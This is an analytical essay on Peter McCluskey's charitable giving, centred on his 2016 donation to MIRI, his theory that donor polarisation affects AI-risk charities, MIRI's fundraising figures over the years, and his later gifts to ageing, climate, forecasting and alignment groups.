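In mid-2014, Yudkowsky was complaining that almost nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risks from AI, and Peter McCluskey found this somewhat plausible. In 2016, at the effective altruism conference EA Global, McCluskey could hardly tell one of MIRI's talks from a talk by someone with mainstream AI credentials.

He gives most of the credit to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. It had less effect than he had hoped on people who already followed the subject, but it made many others willing to voice concern. He thinks they were comfortable citing a book that looked academic and neutral, whereas similar arguments from Yudkowsky and MIRI lacked prestige in universities.

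MIRI had also shifted some of its work towards machine learning, the approach that mainstream researchers expected to lead to human-level AI. McCluskey thought OpenAI, then a new research lab, was quietly moving towards MIRI's concerns, though he was very unsure how far. He credited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with some influence on both.

All this should have made it easier for MIRI to raise money. McCluskey saw signs that it was becoming more competent, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking had drawn more people into MIRI's circle. MIRI had also received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. He doubted MIRI could have won such a grant when mainstream researchers still thought its worries too far-fetched to discuss. Yet donations from its usual supporters had stagnated.

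McCluskey doesn't say what convinced him that MIRI was more competent. He had been following its research, since the *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* list a September 2016 post called "Logical Induction", the name of MIRI's main new result that year. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. His view has some outside support. A forum user troubled by Open Philanthropy's critical review of MIRI's research bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that the next review would be no more favourable, and lost.

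### Donors who wanted a fight

McCluskey suggests that MIRI had benefited from polarisation. Its donors saw one tribe that worried about AI and another that promoted it, which motivated them to support their own side. Once MIRI and mainstream researchers began to sound alike, donors no longer had a clear opponent and lost some of their enthusiasm, just as MIRI's prospects improved.

If he is right, donors give charities a bad incentive. Suppose a charity raises $100,000 more in a year when it denounces AI companies than in a year when it works with them. Even a director who thinks cooperation does more good will notice that it costs the charity enough to pay one or two salaries. McCluskey wanted charities to present themselves as working on a neglected problem. He feared they would instead present themselves as fighting a powerful group of people, and be tempted into "counterproductive alarmism".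 He thought AI risk organisations had resisted the temptation, at least recently, but that donors were taking a risk by continuing to tempt them.

He gives this as part of his reason for the gift, which he made despite being unsure of the value of MIRI's work. A modest gift is a weak incentive. In the example above, $5,000 would replace only a twentieth of what the charity lost by cooperating, and the director would have to know why it was given. McCluskey may have done more by publishing his reasons, if that persuaded other donors to think the same way. His argument is also based more on MIRI's behavior than on the quality of its research, so it justifies a gift only to a charity whose work already has a decent chance of being useful.

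In his forum comments, posted as PeterMcCluskey, he also warned that connecting AI safety to one side of an ideological conflict is risky. Someone replied that campaigners could use ideological language with left-wing audiences and a more neutral tone with others.

### Had donations really stagnated?

MIRI ran its 2016 fundraiser from 16 September to 31 October, with a basic target of $750,000. It received $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the target, though this was its second-biggest fundraiser up to that time. Donations in November and December covered the gap. MIRI announced this on 22 December, the day McCluskey published his post.

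The fundraiser's ranking makes 2016 look better than it probably was. In 2015, MIRI received about $1.43 million in donations, excluding grants, with $960,000 from two fundraisers and $467,000 at other times. In 2016 it skipped the winter fundraiser. The autumn fundraiser and the later donations that covered the gap brought in about $750,000, so MIRI would have needed nearly $680,000 in other donations to match the previous year, much more than it received outside its fundraisers in all of 2015. Meanwhile, its budget rose from $1.65 million to about $1.75 million. McCluskey's claim of stagnation was fair and may have been too generous.

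His explanation for it is much less well supported. MIRI had said during the fundraiser that a few of its regular donors were giving less than usual. The average gift was about $2,350, so MIRI would need about 43 average gifts to replace one donor who normally gave $100,000. When so much depends on a few people, a bad year for their investments could produce the same pattern as a loss of tribal spirit.

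Other donors may have decided that MIRI needed their money less now that Open Philanthropy was supporting it, or may have been put off by Open Philanthropy's criticisms. Some may have switched to the newer safety organisations, which McCluskey says were receiving lots of money. He presents no evidence from donors who had cut back, so there is little reason to prefer his explanation to these.

### Another donor's case for MIRI

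Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician active in effective altruism, chose MIRI for the first time that season. He too started from the growth of mainstream safety research, but argued from marginal value. Two or three years earlier, he had thought the field most needed to attract mainstream researchers, and MIRI's abstract work was poorly suited to that. By late 2016 others were doing this, and he thought they lacked capable people more than money. MIRI had a way of finding new researchers and had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed, with little confidence, that this made MIRI 5 to 20 times more attractive as a place to send money than as a place to send researchers.

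Cotton-Barratt wasn't convinced that MIRI had the right research plan, but he wasn't convinced by anyone else's either. He wanted the field to pursue several plans, and MIRI's was becoming a smaller part of the total. He thought withholding money would be an uncooperative way to change MIRI's direction, and preferred to donate and tell MIRI his concerns. A former MIRI executive who had moved to Open Philanthropy also donated that year and described similar reasons.

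Cotton-Barratt's argument is better for an individual donor because it depends on what the next dollar would buy. MIRI said donations in December and January would have an especially large effect on its hiring plans for 2017 and 2018. McCluskey's argument works only if MIRI or other charities respond to the signal.

Cotton-Barratt wanted to preserve MIRI's perspective, which a much larger field might neglect, whereas McCluskey welcomed MIRI's move towards the mainstream. That fits awkwardly with his 2015 case for a variety of approaches, which he still endorsed, because a gift to MIRI would add less variety as MIRI came to resemble other groups. He might have replied that the alternatives were worse, since most of the newer organisations had not explained their strategies well enough to make him optimistic about the money they were receiving.

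Salamon, who ran CFAR and was on MIRI's board, joined the discussion of Cotton-Barratt's gift. She argued that funders' judgements are unreliable in a field without agreed foundations, so researchers do better if they feel secure and don't choose projects to please funders. She accepted that security might make the typical researcher less productive, but expected it to make the best work more useful, and she thought most of the value came from the best work. Her argument resembles McCluskey's reason for funding CFAR when it didn't have much of a track record. It fits less well with his use of a donation to reward good behaviour, although he wanted to influence how MIRI presented itself more than what it studied.

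### What MIRI does now

MIRI began scaling back its technical alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it started to turn to communications and policy. By the end of 2024, it had concluded that alignment research was moving far too slowly, both at MIRI and elsewhere, and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend work on the most advanced AI. McCluskey's doubts in 2016 were about the value of a small research group, so they are little help in deciding whether to support MIRI's communications and policy work.

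There is little sign that MIRI changed course to please donors, although a charity that wants governments to stop AI companies has a much clearer opponent than MIRI had in 2016. After large gifts in 2020 and 2021, it didn't need to raise money for some time, and at the end of 2024 it still had $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It also said it didn't know how many funders of its old research would support the new strategy, though it thought the simpler message might be easier to fund.

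MIRI raised $3.4 million in its 2025 fundraiser. About 350 donors, 195 of them new, gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the rest. Donors gave $582,427 on 31 December alone, almost as much as in the whole 2016 fundraiser. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. McCluskey's theory of tribes would predict this increase, but AI had also become far more powerful and famous since 2016, which could explain the increase on its own.

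McCluskey has kept up with MIRI's arguments, publishing "Comments on MIRI's The Problem", "If Anyone Builds It" and "IABIED: Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence" in September and October 2025. The last two titles refer to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. The third title suggests he thinks the book's argument is overconfident.

He isn't hostile to slowing AI down. In one forum comment, he largely agreed with a post but said he didn't see much of an argument in it against slowing AI. But he doubts that even the best policies could delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years, and he thinks calling them pauses is misleading. In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* (2026), he estimated how a two-year international pause beginning at the start of 2028 would affect his investments. His central estimate was that the S&P 500 would immediately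 fall 27.8 percent. He also thought a pause was more likely than most people do, and had started selling some of his AI stocks. There is no public record of him giving to MIRI after 2016.

### Orthogonal, forecasting and causes outside AI

The post "Donations", published some time after 31 May 2026, is the most likely place to find his current choices. The only other records of his giving since 2016 are scattered across donation websites and comments.

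One donation website lists six gifts under his name. It gives no amounts and no years, and he added no reasons.

| Recipient | Gifts listed | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 1 | Theoretical research on how to align superintelligent AI |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | 1 | Better forecasting and reasoning, to improve humanity's long-term future |
| Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation | 2 | Medical control of ageing |
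| Founders Pledge Climate Fund | 2 | Climate change, air pollution and energy poverty |

Orthogonal is the only one of the four that works mainly on AI. It studies agent foundations, the mathematics of systems that reason and pursue goals, which was MIRI's speciality for years. Four of the six gifts went to ageing and climate, but those causes' share of his money could be quite different, since one gift to Orthogonal could be larger than all the others combined, and he may also give elsewhere.

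The gifts for research on ageing continue an interest that goes back to the Methuselah Mouse Prize. He has also written a comparison of approaches to such research. He thought the early stages of work by a group he calls LRI were quicker and cheaper than most, but that producing treatments for people would still cost a lot. LRI seemed to him to be looking for treatments that would make patients only a month or two younger, and he thought testing such small effects would require longer trials or many more participants.

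More than three years ago, McCluskey made two $5,000 deposits on Manifund. He then put $1,239 into a project to help people resolve political controversies together and $501 into a blog about forecasting global catastrophes, and later got $225 back from the blog. The site records all three as trades with other users, so they may have been closer to investments than to gifts. About $8,500 of the $10,000 had gone to neither project. As with Salamon, he relied on his own impression of a person when he vouched, in a comment on the site, for Damien, a forecaster he had met in a tournament and found more competent and diligent than most of the highly rated forecasters there.

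McCluskey's most recent dated remark about his giving is a 12 May 2026 reply to *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, which models how much a donor should give each year without knowing when AI will transform the world. The model leaves out investment returns. McCluskey said his donations depend significantly on his expectation that other people will give more as they become richer and more aware of how much AI matters.

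He didn't say how this affects his choices, but the usual conclusion is that a donor should give sooner. If he invested $10,000 at 20 percent a year, he would have $14,400 to give after two years. But if new donors had meanwhile paid for the best projects, so that each dollar did half as much good, his gift would achieve only what $7,200 could achieve today. Waiting would do more good only if his investments grew fast enough to make up for the lost opportunities. He would have less reason to hurry if he funded causes that the new donors are likely to neglect.
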